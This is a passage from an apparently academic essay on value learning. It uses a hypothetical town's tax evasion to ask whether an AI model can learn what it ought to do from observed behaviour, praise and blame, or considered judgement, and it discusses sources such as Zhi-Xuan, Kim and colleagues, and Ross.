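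But how the machine should fill in Ana's return depends on whose wants count. If it serves Ana alone, and she cares only about money, it should hide her income, because paying would leave her 199.70 worse off. If it gives all 1,000 residents equal weight, it should declare the income, because the town gains 300 from her 200. Her neighbours' behaviour can't determine which of these it ought to do. Malicious wants make the problem worse. If the 950 enjoyed watching the school's poorest pupils go without books, a machine that gave everyone's wants equal weight would count that enjoyment in favour of evasion. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Russell recognises antisocial preferences as a difficulty. Excluding them requires judging which wants deserve to be satisfied.

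### Watching people praise, blame and argue

So far the observer has mostly looked at what people do with their money, but a continuous observer would also hear them talk. It would notice that evaders keep quiet about their returns, make excuses when a neighbour finds out, and apologise to the head teacher. It might hear people criticise a rich evader more than a poor one, or argue about whether someone with a sick child should have to pay. All of this is behaviour, and most of it would make little sense if people in the town thought evasion was fine.

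This is the best answer to the objection that observation can't distinguish a norm from a habit. The tax returns alone suggest that the town accepts evasion, but the excuses and apologies suggest that it has a norm of paying, which most people break and feel they should keep. Language models may help an observer use such evidence, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these models may pick up roughly what words like "fair" mean by learning to imitate human text. An observer could then learn what the residents count as a good excuse and apply that standard to a case they hadn't discussed.

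Blame and excuses are imperfect evidence, though. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people judge the same conduct more harshly when they dislike its outcome, invent explanations for what they have already done, and forget moral rules after cheating. If the school roof fell in, residents might condemn tax evasion they had tolerated for years, and it would be hard to tell which reaction showed their real standard. People may also call the tax fair because saying otherwise sounds bad.

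Even perfect evidence of this kind would show only what the residents believe, and they could be wrong. In 1838, Pennsylvania's legislators voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. Kim and colleagues use this vote to show that a majority can't make something right. This would hold even if the legislators had been entirely sincere and had explained their reasons at length. An observer with a transcript could have found the flaws in those reasons, but only by applying a standard of good reasoning and equal treatment that it hadn't got from counting who agreed.

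### Stating the missing premise

The remaining reply accepts that conduct alone can't show what people ought to do, and openly adds a normative premise, for example that an assistant ought to follow the judgements people would reach after careful thought. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards shows that an observer needs some normative assumption even to separate wants from mistakes, so perhaps the observer should use a good one and state it.

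Spizzirri objects that this moves the gap between "is" and "ought" without closing it, and Kim and colleagues ask what facts would justify the premise. Both points are sound, but the same question can be asked of any ethical principle, including generalisation. If facts alone can't justify an "ought", that is not a special defect of this premise. Its defenders still need to argue for it. A respectable argument for deferring to considered judgement comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people are to ethics what observations are to science.

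The comparison with science slightly overstates how reliable moral judgements are. Scientists can check one instrument against another, whereas research that Kim and colleagues cite found professional ethicists' judgements about as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as anyone else's. Still, people can notice and correct for such biases, and doing so is part of careful thought. Writing the premise down also lets Ana see how much depends on it.

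| What the assistant ought to do | What it puts on Ana's return |
|---|---|
| Act as most residents act | Hides her income |
| Serve Ana's wants alone, if she cares only about money | Hides her income |
| Serve every resident's wants equally | Declares it |
| Follow what residents say is fair | Probably declares it |
| Follow what residents would conclude after careful thought | Depends on what they would conclude |

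The assistant has the same year of observations in every row. The answer in the fourth row is only "probably" because residents have called the tax fair, which is not quite the same as saying that Ana must pay while 950 others don't. A person could consistently think that everyone should contribute and that nobody has to go first. The assistant would learn more by asking residents about this than by observing another year of tax returns.

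The premise in the last row is the most attractive in principle and the hardest to apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see promise in estimating what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder, but note that this doesn't help when someone's values change for reasons other than learning or reasoning. The evaders also save money each year, which gives them a motive to conclude that nobody has to be the first to pay. If they reached that conclusion after long and honest discussion, the premise would imply that Ana's assistant should hide her income. Anyone who thinks she should pay regardless would then have to reject the premise, and no further observation of the town could show that they were wrong to reject it.

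Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer the premise that an assistant should meet standards suited to its role and agreed by the people it affects. Ana's neighbours might accept such a standard more readily than they would pay their taxes on their own. Each of them loses by being the only honest taxpayer, but if every assistant in town refused to falsify returns, each neighbour would be 100 better off than if nobody paid. The town's assistants could learn from observation that such an agreement was available and what it would be worth, but the residents would still have to make it.
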